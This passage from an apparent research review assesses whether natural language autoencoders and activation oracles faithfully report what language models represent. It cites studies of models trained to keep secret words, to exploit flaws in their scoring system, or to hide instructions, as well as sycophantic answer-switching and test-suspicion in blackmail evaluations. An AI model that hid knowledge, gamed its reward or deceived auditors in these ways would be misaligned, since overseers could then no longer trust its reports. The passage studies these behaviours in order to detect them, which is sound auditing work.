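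Verbalizers that answer questions are also sensitive to how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues further trained several NLA verbalizers to work as activation oracles and found that rewording the question alone shifted scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. In one test, scores differed between "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", the second of which suggests an answer. The oracles also gave invented reasons with confidence. When the topic was bypassing electronic locks, one oracle answered that users choose the phrase "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable. The team thinks their narrow set of training questions probably made both faults worse.

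Two NLAs trained in the same way can differ because training involves random choices, which researchers fix with a number called a seed. Bazzani and Mossing trained each version of their NLA for Qwen3-8B with three seeds. Results on one test, which measured whether descriptions revealed that the target had made up a fact, varied so much between seeds that they refused to use it to compare versions. How a team applies a recipe also affects the results. Under the same judge, 93 per cent of claims from Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B were unsupported, compared with 84 per cent from Lek and colleagues' own version, which used a different model to write the warm-start analyses.

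Whether a description mentions a fact can depend on which layer the activation comes from. Bazzani and Mossing trained their basic NLA only on activations from layer 24, yet for six secret-keeping models it named the secret more reliably when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found differences between layers in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network sometimes mentioned these flaws as a known phenomenon, while an NLA trained two-thirds of the way up mentioned individual flaws but not the general phenomenon. If a description from one layer omits something, the target model may still represent it at another layer.

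Position in the text has a similar effect. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, descriptions named the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's reply than at any other token. Information about an invented fact, by contrast, was about equally likely to appear anywhere in the invented passage. In some of the blackmail tests, Claude wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions of the tokens right next to that statement did not mention the suspicion. Anthropic gives more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, because they are more often true, but doing so would discount a fact that appears at only one token.

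The descriptions also vary with the amount of training. All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores improved during the first 100 rounds of reconstruction training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the target solved mathematics problems and when a book was written. The NLA with the highest reconstruction score was therefore not the best one for either purpose.

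Finally, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the judging model, Haiku 4.5, as generally reliable but say that it sometimes puts claims in the wrong category. Suppose it mislabels one in ten true claims and one in ten false ones. A true accuracy of 24 per cent would then appear as 29 per cent (0.24 × 0.9 + 0.76 × 0.1), and a true accuracy of 64 per cent would appear as 61. Errors of this size could not produce the large gap between themes and details. The four-point gap between entities and details is less secure, since it could arise if the judge is slightly less accurate on one kind of claim.

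### Rewarding accurate claims

An obvious repair is to reward the verbalizer for being right. Bazzani and Mossing took three NLAs that had finished 500 rounds of ordinary training and continued for 50 more with an extra term in the reward. In each round the verbalizer writes eight descriptions of an activation. Claude Opus 4.8 receives these in random order, together with the passage up to that token and four short continuations written by the target model. It checks claims about the text against the passage and claims about what comes next against the continuations, and gives each description a score s from 1 to 9. The reward is then

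reward = −(reconstruction error) + 0.0213 × (s − 5)/4

A score of 9 adds 0.0213 to the reward, a score of 5 adds nothing and a score of 1 subtracts 0.0213. These small amounts matter because reinforcement learning here depends only on how the eight descriptions compare with one another. Bazzani and Mossing chose the constant so that the judge's score would account for about half of the variation in reward.

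The judge's instructions are meant to stop the verbalizer from avoiding errors by saying very little. Specific, correct claims get the most credit, false claims get a heavy penalty, and true but empty statements such as "this is a text about a topic" get almost no credit. Claims that the judge can't check, including those about the model's inner state, get neither credit nor a penalty.

Bazzani and Mossing measured the effect on 1,000 documents, about two-thirds of them web pages and the rest chatbot conversations. They report that the accuracy of checkable claims improved substantially, with no meaningful loss on most of their other tests. However, Opus 4.8 both gave the reward and graded the final test, so some of the improvement could come from the verbalizer learning what Opus 4.8 accepts. Having a different judge grade the final test would be a better check.

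An earlier attempt penalized false claims throughout training. False claims became rarer, but mainly because the descriptions became vague. One example is a notice about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, which breaks off after "would like to raise awareness of". The table compares part of the ordinary NLA's description with the corresponding part from the NLA penalized throughout training.

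| Training | How the description identifies the event |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | A "UC Berkeley student organization presentation" that promotes a "Korean language club at Loyola Chicago" |
| Penalty on false claims throughout | An "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting" |

The first description names two universities, both wrong. The second contains no such error but is less informative, and neither mentions Cornell. The penalty encourages vagueness. If the verbalizer can identify the right university only a quarter of the time, it will usually be penalized for naming one, but almost never for writing "likely university setting". The 50-round version mostly avoided this problem. Its vagueness, as scored by Opus 4.8, rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

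The short phase of accuracy training had one drawback that matters for audits. In a separate test, Bazzani and Mossing artificially added a concept to the target's activations while it processed unrelated documents, and the verbalizer mentioned the concept less often after the training than before. An added concept is present in the activation but absent from the passage, as an unspoken suspicion would be. A verbalizer that learns to prefer claims the passage supports may therefore become less likely to report such content. Lek and colleagues warn that supervision from the source text would bias descriptions away from information found only in activations.

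The forum post's reward takes less compute because it needs no judging model. It searches the passage for each name or number in the description, and the score is the share it finds. If a description mentions Jake and 17 and only Jake occurs in the passage, the score is 0.5. Reconstruction did not get worse (FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419), so the false names were not needed for that level of performance. But the search does not check whether a claim is true. "Jake sold the house" would get full credit for the name even if the passage described Jake buying it.

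Lek and colleagues tried a repair that doesn't use the source text at all. They start from a weakness in the ordinary reward. For activations of length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can reach from a description is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The statement "east or west" is true and rules out half the possibilities, but east and west cancel, so μ is zero and the error is 2, the same as with no description. The verbalizer gets no reward for this partial truth.

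An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the description "east or west" is enough for the reconstructor to identify east, so the verbalizer earns a reward for it. The table shows the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

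| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard recipe, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93 | 84 | 72 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 | 78 | 61 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none released | 81 | 73 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as the standard ones for identifying properties of the passage and choosing its continuation. Lek and colleagues caution that their runs also differed in other ways, which makes it hard to attribute the results to the new reward alone. Even the best of these NLAs made more unsupported claims than supported ones.

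## Experiments that remove the activation or change what the target knows

A verbalizer can give a correct answer without finding that answer in the activation. Suppose the target model has processed a sentence about paella, and a researcher asks an activation oracle which country the dish comes from. If the oracle answers "Spain", the activation may have contained the link to Spain, or the oracle, which is also a language model, may have recovered only the word "paella" and supplied the country from its own knowledge. In the second case, the answer would not show that the target had linked paella to Spain.

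This example shows two problems, text inversion and shared knowledge. In text inversion, the verbalizer answers by recovering the words near the activation, without reading any deeper state. Shared knowledge is a problem because a verbalizer usually starts as a copy of its target and already knows most of what the target knows, so a researcher can mistake that knowledge for something the verbalizer read from the activation. Comparing descriptions with the source text exposes neither problem, because both can produce true statements. To detect them, researchers have to remove the activation and see whether the answers get worse, or change what the target knows and see whether the answers change with it.

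### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two existing methods, the untrained Patchscopes and the trained LatentQA verbalizer, on six sets of factual questions that earlier papers had used to evaluate verbalizers. The questions ask for facts such as a country's currency, the sport an athlete plays or the company behind a product. Li and colleagues also ran a text-only baseline, in which a model receives the target's input text and the question but no activation. The same language model served as target, verbalizer and baseline. The table gives the average share of correct answers for two models with 8 billion parameters each.

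| Method | What it receives from the target | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LatentQA verbalizer | All the activations at one layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text-only baseline | The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the baseline on average. For Llama, the trained verbalizer did better than the baseline on some sets of questions (0.84 against 0.76 for athletes' sports) and worse on others (0.45 against 0.58 for the country a dish comes from). Patchscopes trailed the baseline even though it produced 32 answers to each question, one for each layer where the researchers inserted the activation, and the question counted as correct if any of the 32 was right. Its score was also unstable: the Llama average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues ran the same tests one after another instead of in parallel.

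The trained verbalizer never saw the text, so whatever it learned about the athlete or the dish came from the activations. But a model can answer the questions just as well from the text alone, so a high score cannot show that a verbalizer recovers anything from the activations beyond the words of the text.

Text inversion can explain the scores only if the activations preserve enough of the text. To test this, Li and colleagues trained separate models to reproduce the target's input from its activations at layer 15. With every token's activation, the reproduction was almost word for word, but with only one activation, it kept the sentence structure and got the details wrong. "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" came back as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", and the sister of Percy and Eric Snow became the sister of Michael and Joe Swan. These mistakes closely resemble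 the false names in NLA descriptions. They are some evidence that a single activation often preserves the kind of thing under discussion but not its name, although the researchers stopped training the model that made them before it had finished learning.

They then gave the recovered text to an ordinary Llama along with the original questions. With text recovered from all the activations, its accuracy averaged 0.64 over the six sets, the same as the trained verbalizer's. With text recovered from one activation, the best average was about 0.3, not far below the 0.38 that Patchscopes reached with 32 attempts. A verbalizer could therefore have reached its scores by text inversion, but these experiments don't show whether it did.

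### Facts that only the target has learned

A better test uses facts that only the target has learned. Li and colleagues created the PersonaQA dataset for this purpose. It describes 72 fictional people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The researchers generated 500 short biographies and interviews per person and trained the target on them. At test time the target processed only a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbalizer had to name his country or favourite food from the resulting activations.

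The data has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version reassigns the same attributes at random, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the third version, the names and attributes are all invented, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball. The table shows Llama's accuracy on the country question.

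| What the target learned | Text-only baseline | LatentQA verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the names | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Invented people and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verbalizer's accuracy of 0.72 was twice the baseline's, but part of that lead comes from the scoring, which counted only the first 20 tokens of an answer. The baseline is a chat model that tends to run on or refuse, while the verbalizer had been trained to answer briefly. When names no longer revealed a person's country, the verbalizer's accuracy fell to 0.03. For invented people, it was zero on all six attributes. The target had learned something about these people, though. When Li and colleagues had it complete phrases such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", it scored 0.86 on countries and between 0.50 and 0.92 on the other attributes.

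Patchscopes got some answers right on the shuffled data, scoring 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games. But a text-only model given 32 tries at each question scored 0.19 on both. The number of popular sports is small, so 32 guesses will often include the right one.

Li and colleagues also marked the verbalizer's answers about the shuffled target against the original, unshuffled attributes. On countries, 94 per cent matched. The verbalizer still placed Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan, although the target had been trained on hundreds of texts that placed him in France. Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer was using its own associations with the name. That is the most likely explanation, but the target had also started out as a Llama model with the same associations. The new training may not have erased them from the target's activations, and the verbalizer could have been reading them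 there.

Another of their experiments rules this out by reversing the roles, so that only the verbalizer learned about the invented people. A verbalizer that reported only what the activations contained should have scored zero, but the LatentQA verbalizer scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute. Some of the correct answers could be guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values in this version of the data. But even a lucky guess of "Veloria" had to come from the verbalizer, because the target had never encountered the word. An auditor who trusted these answers would have wrongly concluded that the target had learned about these people.

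The zeros for invented people are harder to interpret, because the verbalizer may have failed to read a fact in the activation, or the fact may not have been there. A model can store a person's country in its weights and retrieve it only when the text requires it, as "Gravos Brixuna is from" does but "My name is Gravos Brixuna" may not. Li and colleagues trained simple probes on activations from a larger set of invented people, and the probes averaged about 0.25 over the six attributes, so the facts were at best weakly present in a form that a probe could detect.

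The verbalizer may also be able to report a word only if that word appeared in its training. When both models had learned about the invented world, the LatentQA verbalizer averaged 0.24 on people left out of its own training, about the same as the probes. Guessing among ten or fewer values would account for much of that score. Still, a verbalizer that was never trained on the word "Veloria" is unlikely to produce it, even if the activation clearly encodes it. This would be a limitation for auditors, but a narrower one than an inability to read the target's knowledge.

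One way to reduce shared knowledge is to use a verbalizer from a different model family. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, and it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six sets of factual questions. For a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, it gave the country of origin as Japan. They acknowledge that better training might fix this.

Their experiments cover small models, mostly question-answering tasks, and two methods that predate activation oracles and NLAs. Karvonen and colleagues therefore repeated the shuffled test with their oracles, on their own 100-person version of the data. Accuracy on the open models was about 14 per cent, against about 5 per cent for the same models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared an attribute value, so guessing would succeed perhaps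 3 to 5 per cent of the time. The oracles had never trained on the biographies or on the models that learned them, and the input text contained only a name.

These results survive both objections, but they are modest. On the open models the oracle was wrong about six times in seven, and because nobody had trained it to express doubt, it often answered anyway. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the targets' knowledge was brittle. The targets answered more than 80 per cent of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes/no questions about the same facts. Perhaps no verbalizer could have done much better with those activations.

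### The same words in different states

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) examines the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released for the open Qwen3 models. About 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples for these oracles involve predicting words near an activation, which trains them directly in text inversion. If the target has just written "modular arithmetic" and is about to switch approaches, an oracle that says the target is uncertain about modular arithmetic may only be repeating the phrase.

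Many of the answers were too vague to check. The researchers asked 77 questions about the target's reasoning on 33 problems in mathematics, physics and logic, and a judging model classed 49.4 per cent of the answers as vague or generic. More specific answers were often wrong. When the target was given a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in BANANA, a different problem that calls for similar mathematics.

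To rule out text inversion, Jakkli and colleagues looked for cases in which the words were the same but the target's situation differed. They gave Qwen3-32B either a complete problem, such as one stating a swimming pool's length and width, or a version without the dimensions. They collected 54 neutral fragments from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in either case. An oracle that read the target's state should have answered differently for the two. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing. It also reported missing information 59 per cent of the time when the problem was complete.

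This is strong evidence that the oracle was of no use for this purpose, but weaker evidence about why. The activations over a few bland words may carry little trace of a missing dimension. If a probe could separate the two conditions using those activations, that would suggest the information was there and the oracle failed to report it.

The researchers did train a probe for sycophancy, which is changing an answer to please the user. They found prompts on which Qwen3-32B switched its answer from A to B after a hint about the user's preference, then justified B without mentioning the user. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random sycophantic case above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. The oracle's best AUC was 0.60, when it had the activations of the whole reply. With only ten cases of each kind, the standard error is about 0.13, so 0.60 could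 easily be luck. The probe reached 0.77, but on the same examples it had learned from, which inflates its score. The comparison suggests but does not establish that the activations held more information than the oracle reported.

The result was clearest in the arithmetic test, where the target had to answer a problem immediately and the oracle had to predict that answer from the activations just before it. The oracle kept predicting 10 and 12, including for problems whose answers were −8369 and 138. Jakkli and colleagues did not check whether the right number ranked high among the oracle's likely answers, so a bias towards default numbers may have hidden some real signal.

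The oracle did a little better at explaining why the target was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10 per cent of its explanations of roughly 2,300 such moments were specific and correct. The researchers then removed every case that a language model could explain from the preceding text, which left about 100. They also edited the earlier reasoning in 15 examples so that the target backtracked for a different reason, without changing the words where the activation was read. In one example, the target originally used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 is 391, and in the edited version it checked the last digit. The oracle's explanation changed to match, but the phrase "units digit" appeared just before the activation.

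Whenever an explanation changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from the nearby text. This is consistent with text inversion, but an oracle that read the target's state would also mention digits when the target was about to reconsider a check on digits. The edits would distinguish the two possibilities only if the new reason for backtracking did not appear in the nearby text.

Another case study tests an oracle that shares knowledge with its target. The Qwen3 models know about subjects that are censored in China, such as the persecution of Falun Gong, but evade questions about them. The oracle readily said that the target was hiding information. When the researchers ran the same oracle without any activations, it sometimes revealed more. Its training had apparently loosened the restrictions it inherited from Qwen, so it was answering from its own weights. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read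 the conversation as text did about as well as the oracle on most prompts. The study used only three prompts, but they show that an oracle can give a correct and revealing answer here without using the activation.

Jakkli and colleagues recommend that every evaluation of an oracle include a run with no activation, which shows how much the oracle can answer from the question and its own knowledge. The text-only baseline complements this run by also showing what can be inferred from the target's input. They consider their results bad news for current oracles but think the limitations look fixable.

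The oracle also had some successes. Given four possible reasons for a change of direction, it chose correctly on 66 per cent of 15 questions, compared with 47 per cent for a model that saw only the words at that point, a difference of three questions. Its lead was clearer at recovering the words just before an activation, where it scored 45 per cent on a measure of overlap and the text-only model scored 19.5 per cent. The oracle can therefore extract information from activations, but that information is the preceding text.

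### Secret words

The best evidence that verbalizers use more than the text comes from the Taboo models, which hint at a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time. Each of the 20 models had a different secret, so an oracle that always named the same one of those words would have been right 5 per cent of the time. The oracle had never trained on these models, so it could not have learned which word belonged to which.

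Another of their secret-keeping tests is less convincing. The target received a hidden instruction in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, and had to follow it without revealing it. The oracle recovered 59 per cent of these instructions, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. But text inversion remains a possible explanation, because the encoded secret was in the target's input and the oracle could in principle have recovered that text and decoded it.

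Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report the cleanest test in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used three Taboo versions of each of the four open models for which Anthropic had released NLAs, one for each of the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". All three versions of a model processed the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The researchers then ran the released verbalizer, without further training, on the activation at every token.

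At the positions where the text was identical, the descriptions named the model's own secret 12 to 25 per cent of the time, depending on the original model, and one of the other two secrets at most 2.8 per cent of the time. In one example, three versions of Gemma-3-12B processed the question "What is the secret word in this text?" At the same token, the verbalizer described moon trivia for the first, word associations for "ship" for the second and vocabulary about snow and ice for the third.

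Only the activations differed across the three models, so the activations must have determined which word appeared. Text inversion can't explain the different words, because the text was the same for all three. Shared knowledge can't explain them either, because the verbalizer was also the same, and its own bias towards a word would have produced that word for all three models.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reaches the same conclusion by subtracting the original model's activations from those of each Taboo model. The prompts were neutral, and the subtraction should cancel most of what the text contributes to both models' activations. For most of the 20 secret words, the descriptions named the word far more often for the model that held it than for the others. The exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which the verbalizer mentioned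 frequently whatever the model's secret was.

In several models, the secret word was easiest to recover at tokens before the user's message. These tokens are the same standard introduction in every conversation, so recovering the word doesn't require a clever question.

These results may not generalize far. Training a model to think constantly about one word probably leaves an unusually strong mark on its activations. Karvonen and colleagues mixed 90 per cent ordinary conversation into the training data of their Taboo models to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that such narrow training is much simpler than the training of a real product. A secret word is also very simple to report. Recovering "moon" shows that a verbalizer can name a concept that the text never mentions, but not that it can report a plan, a motive or a reason for changing an answer. Jakkli and colleagues' oracles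 did badly on tasks closer to these.

A description's failure to mention something is also weak evidence that the model doesn't know it. Torrielli and colleagues found that about 73 per cent of descriptions failed to mention a secret that the model had learned to keep throughout every conversation, even for Gemma-3-27B, whose descriptions mentioned it most often.

### Concepts that researchers add

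Steering is another way to put something in the activation that isn't in the text. Researchers choose a direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept and add it while the target is running. Jakkli and colleagues steered a Qwen3 model towards pirates at increasing strengths and asked the oracle whether the model was behaving strangely and what it was thinking about. At a low strength, the model's output was nearly identical to normal, and a language model that read only this text detected no change, but the oracle did.

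The result passes the text-only control, and the oracle's prior knowledge could not have made it more likely to report steering in that run than in an unsteered one. But the result covers only one concept. Bazzani and Mossing tested their NLAs on 58 concepts, adding each at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B while the model processed unrelated documents. As with some of the secret words, the basic NLA named the added concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24, on which it was trained. The verbalizer could not have inferred the added concept from the documents or its general knowledge, so its descriptions must have drawn on the activations.

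Added concepts are easier to detect than natural ones. In the main version of this test, the added vector was as long as a typical activation at that layer. A natural concept, such as a model's passing suspicion that it is being tested, may be weaker and may be spread over several directions. Steering experiments therefore show what verbalizers can detect when the signal is strong, but are a poor guide to how much they miss.

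### What a writer's style gives away

Bazzani and Mossing also looked for knowledge that a model has but doesn't state when asked. They chose three facts about a text's author that would help predict its next words: the age group of a blogger, the period when a book was written (one of three between 1700 and 1920) and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

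Qwen3-8B then predicted each attribute, once from the document and once from NLA descriptions of activations at four to eight random positions in it. The experiment used 32 wordings of the question to check that the result didn't depend on a bad one. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost all of the wordings. The NLA therefore beat a text-only baseline that used the same model, unlike the LatentQA verbalizer in the tests by Li and colleagues.

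Bazzani and Mossing interpret this as latent knowledge. They think Qwen's activations encode facts about a writer, such as being a native speaker of Thai, because these help predict the next word, but that Qwen's training as an assistant did not train it to say so. The verbalizer receives only the activation, so the activation must contain at least some evidence about the writer.

It is less clear that Qwen had already drawn the conclusion. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the documents contain plenty of clues for a skilled reader. The verbalizer may have drawn the conclusion instead, from the activation's traces of details such as an odd choice of article or an unusual verb form. The warm start could have taught it to do that, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote the analyses, was free to mention the writer's background or the period of the prose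 wherever these would help predict the next words. Some of the skill that made the descriptions useful may therefore have come from Sonnet.

The comparison was also uneven because Qwen received eight sampled descriptions for every position, or between 32 and 64 per document, but read the document itself only once per question. Many of those descriptions may have repeated the same hint in plain words, which would help a small model even if it could have worked out everything in them from the text with more effort.

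A fairer text-only baseline would train a copy of Qwen3-8B on Sonnet's analyses, with the passage as input instead of the activation. The copy would write the same number of descriptions as the NLA, and the same reader would use them to answer. If the NLA's descriptions still led to better answers, the advantage would be much harder to attribute to Sonnet or to repetition. If the two did equally well, Bazzani and Mossing's result would mainly show that Qwen answers better when told what to look for.

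## Experiments with false explanations that still reconstruct well

In the hypothetical example with the Korean kings, a false name barely changed the reconstruction score. Experiments have measured how much false text real descriptions can contain before the reconstruction gets worse. In some, researchers train a verbalizer to write false claims. In others, they edit finished descriptions and run them through the reconstructor again.

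### Training a verbalizer on false summaries

In 2026, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, used Anthropic's released code to train an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changing only what Claude wrote about each passage for the warm start. With normal analyses, their NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's version. They attributed the difference to their smaller training set (20,000 documents instead of 100,000).

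The first experiment added one sentence to the end of every analysis: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The line comes from the Roman senator Cato and was chosen because Qwen was very unlikely to hold this opinion. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with the sentence, but it stopped completely within the first 100 of the 780 steps of reconstruction training. A sentence that appears in every description can't help the reconstructor tell one activation from another, and it uses up part of the 150-token limit. The verbalizer gets more reward by filling that space with words that depend on the activation.

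The team then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into each analysis so that it would be hard to remove. One analysis compared the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9 per cent of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6 per cent did. At the end, two descriptions in 1,000 mentioned it. One referred to Carthage College, and neither expressed fondness for Carthage.

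Reconstruction training therefore removes some errors inherited from the warm start, namely text unrelated to the activation. False claims that change with the passage are a harder case. To test them, the team asked Claude to work out which features of a passage matter for predicting the next word, and then to write something related but entirely false. One passage advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. The passage broke off at the word "wheat". Claude quoted that word correctly but placed it in an invented digression about Japanese pottery. Claude almost always quoted the ending correctly, although it was told to make every statement false.

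To measure accuracy, the team ran both NLAs on 1,000 new passages. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and scored how accurately each claim described the passage, skipping any it couldn't check. The team calls a claim that is true of the passage "plausible" because it may still be wrong about the target's computation.

| Measure | Normal analyses | False analyses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start, when the reconstructor reads Claude's analyses | 0.61 | 0.33 |
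| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false analyses made reconstruction much worse at first, but reconstruction training almost eliminated the gap. The two finished NLAs differ by only 0.02 in FVE, while one makes about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other, so their reconstruction scores give almost no indication of this difference. Training made the NLA that started from false analyses slightly more truthful, but it made the normal one much less truthful, which fits the rise in unsupported claims that Lek and colleagues found in their open models.

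The normal NLA was already wrong more than nine times in ten, so the experiment compares a very inaccurate NLA with an almost completely inaccurate one. It doesn't show that a false NLA could match the score of the much more accurate NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. The team tested only one fairly small and dated model, and they present the result as a reason for doubt if it holds at larger scale.

A false claim can also contain useful words. One test passage, about strength training, breaks off mid-word at "exer". The explanation from the NLA with the false start described a book about exercise programmes for rehabilitation and gave "exer" as the end of the text. There is no book, so a judge would mark that claim false, but the reconstructor can still get the subject, exercise, and the last token, "exer", from the explanation. Explanations can therefore contain a good deal of information even when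 the plausibility rate is 0.7 per cent.

### A few true words, or falsehoods with a pattern

The MATS team suggest two reasons why the false descriptions still reconstruct well. First, a few true words, mostly about the last token, are enough for a decent reconstruction. Second, the false claims vary with the passage in a regular way, so the reconstructor can learn what each kind of false claim indicates.

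There is good evidence for the first. Anthropic's warm-start instructions, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce, require the final feature in each analysis to describe the very end of the passage. The verbalizers learn this format and keep it. The MATS team cite an earlier experiment on how much this final paragraph matters, reported in the LessWrong post *some observations about nla explanations*. It used the public NLA for Gemma-3-12B on 40,000 tokens, half from ordinary documents and half from chats. Removing the last paragraph of each description raised the reconstruction error far more than removing the first two, which did little harm.

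The post also reports that replacing paragraphs with ones from a randomly chosen description consistently made reconstruction worse than deleting them did. The reconstructor was therefore using the paragraphs' content.

Some of the damage from deleting the last paragraph could come from the unfamiliar format, because the reconstructor had trained on descriptions that ended with one. To avoid this problem, the MATS team ran a side experiment in which they trained an NLA whose warm start contained only the last paragraph of each of Claude's analyses. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps, so one paragraph is evidently enough for nearly the full score. The last token alone may not be enough, since these paragraphs also contain invented quotations and guesses about what comes next, and training could have moved other information into them.

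Bazzani and Mossing made a cleaner measurement that doesn't involve a verbalizer. They trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B to rebuild activations from only the last 12 tokens of the passage, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents. A verbalizer that recovered those tokens could therefore score well even if everything else it wrote was false.

A quick follow-up to the MATS experiments dropped descriptions and used a warm start that trained the verbalizer to reproduce the last 64 tokens of the passage. The reconstructor reached 0.81 when given the exact tokens, but the verbalizer was bad at recovering them, and the round trip scored only 0.19. Reconstruction training raised this to 0.67, by which time the verbalizer was writing imitations of the passages. For a passage about a web company warning a television network that another web company was cheating it, the verbalizer wrote about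 a woman's search for a reliable web developer. The details were wrong, but the gist and the final word, "a", were right. Normal analyses, false analyses and imitation quotations all led to scores between 0.67 and 0.70.

If reconstruction depends mostly on the last token, the average score may also be a poor guide to the activations that matter most in an audit. According to the LessWrong post, activations at whole words are easy to reconstruct, while those at spaces and punctuation are hard. The post explains that the word "rhythmic" already reveals most of what a model is likely to be representing there, whereas a space can occur in any context. A high average FVE could therefore come mainly from ordinary words. The planned rhyme on "rabbit" appeared at a line break, one of the harder kinds of token.

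The second explanation has less direct support, but its simplest form is plausible. Claude's false statements about a textile workshop were still about crafts and materials. A reconstructor could learn that claims about Portuguese fishing villages and their crafts tend to accompany passages about folk art. The MATS team also suggest that Claude's choice of falsehoods might carry traces of the passage that no reader would notice, though their results don't test this. They draw an analogy with experiments on subliminal learning, in which a model picked up another model's favourite animal by training on numbers that the other model had chosen.

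The two explanations are compatible, and simple edits to the false descriptions could show how much each contributes. One edit would remove every mention of the last token. Another would keep those mentions and replace the other claims with claims from a different passage.

### Deleting claims and rewriting descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could help distinguish true claims from false ones. They reasoned that a claim that doesn't reflect the activation should contribute little to reconstructing it, so they deleted claims one at a time from the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions and measured the increase in error. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one. Among the false claims, deleting one related to the passage increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one, which fits the idea that false but relevant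 claims carry information.

These averages were too noisy to be useful for single claims, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". The average difference between true and false claims may not be due to their truth. Claims about themes are true more often than claims about details, and a theme probably accounts for more of the activation than a detail does. Deleting true claims would then harm the reconstruction more because more of them are about themes. Comparing true and false claims of the same kind would remove this confound.

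They also rewrote whole descriptions. As described earlier, paraphrasing, translating into French and shuffling the bullet points lowered FVE only slightly. Dingeto ran similar tests on the public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using a different score:

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

Here cos(ĥ, h) is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and the original activation, after subtracting the average activation. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. The floor, which is the average similarity between mismatched reconstructions and activations, was almost exactly zero, so r is in effect the cosine. The unaltered descriptions scored 0.84. That corresponds to explaining roughly 0.84², or 71 per cent, of the variance, so the score is closer to the FVEs reported elsewhere than it looks.

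| Change to the description | Score r |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask the function words ("the", "of") | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

The score depends almost entirely on the content words and little on the exact wording. This agrees with the tests on Claude and is good evidence that the reconstructor responds to meaning.

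### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto's main audit measures how much the reconstruction depends on each specific claim. A language model changes one claim c in a description z to a false alternative and leaves everything else alone. The measure is the drop in score:

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c flipped)

A claim counts as grounded if flipping it lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold. For example, a description that mentions King Sejong might be changed to mention King Jungjong. If the score then falls from 0.84 to 0.83, the claim is ungrounded, because the drop of 0.01 is below all three thresholds that Dingeto used.

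The audit works only if each edit is small and changes just the intended claim. One model that Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made claims appear about seven times more grounded than they were. The audit therefore used another model, which changed only the intended claim in 99.3 per cent of its edits.

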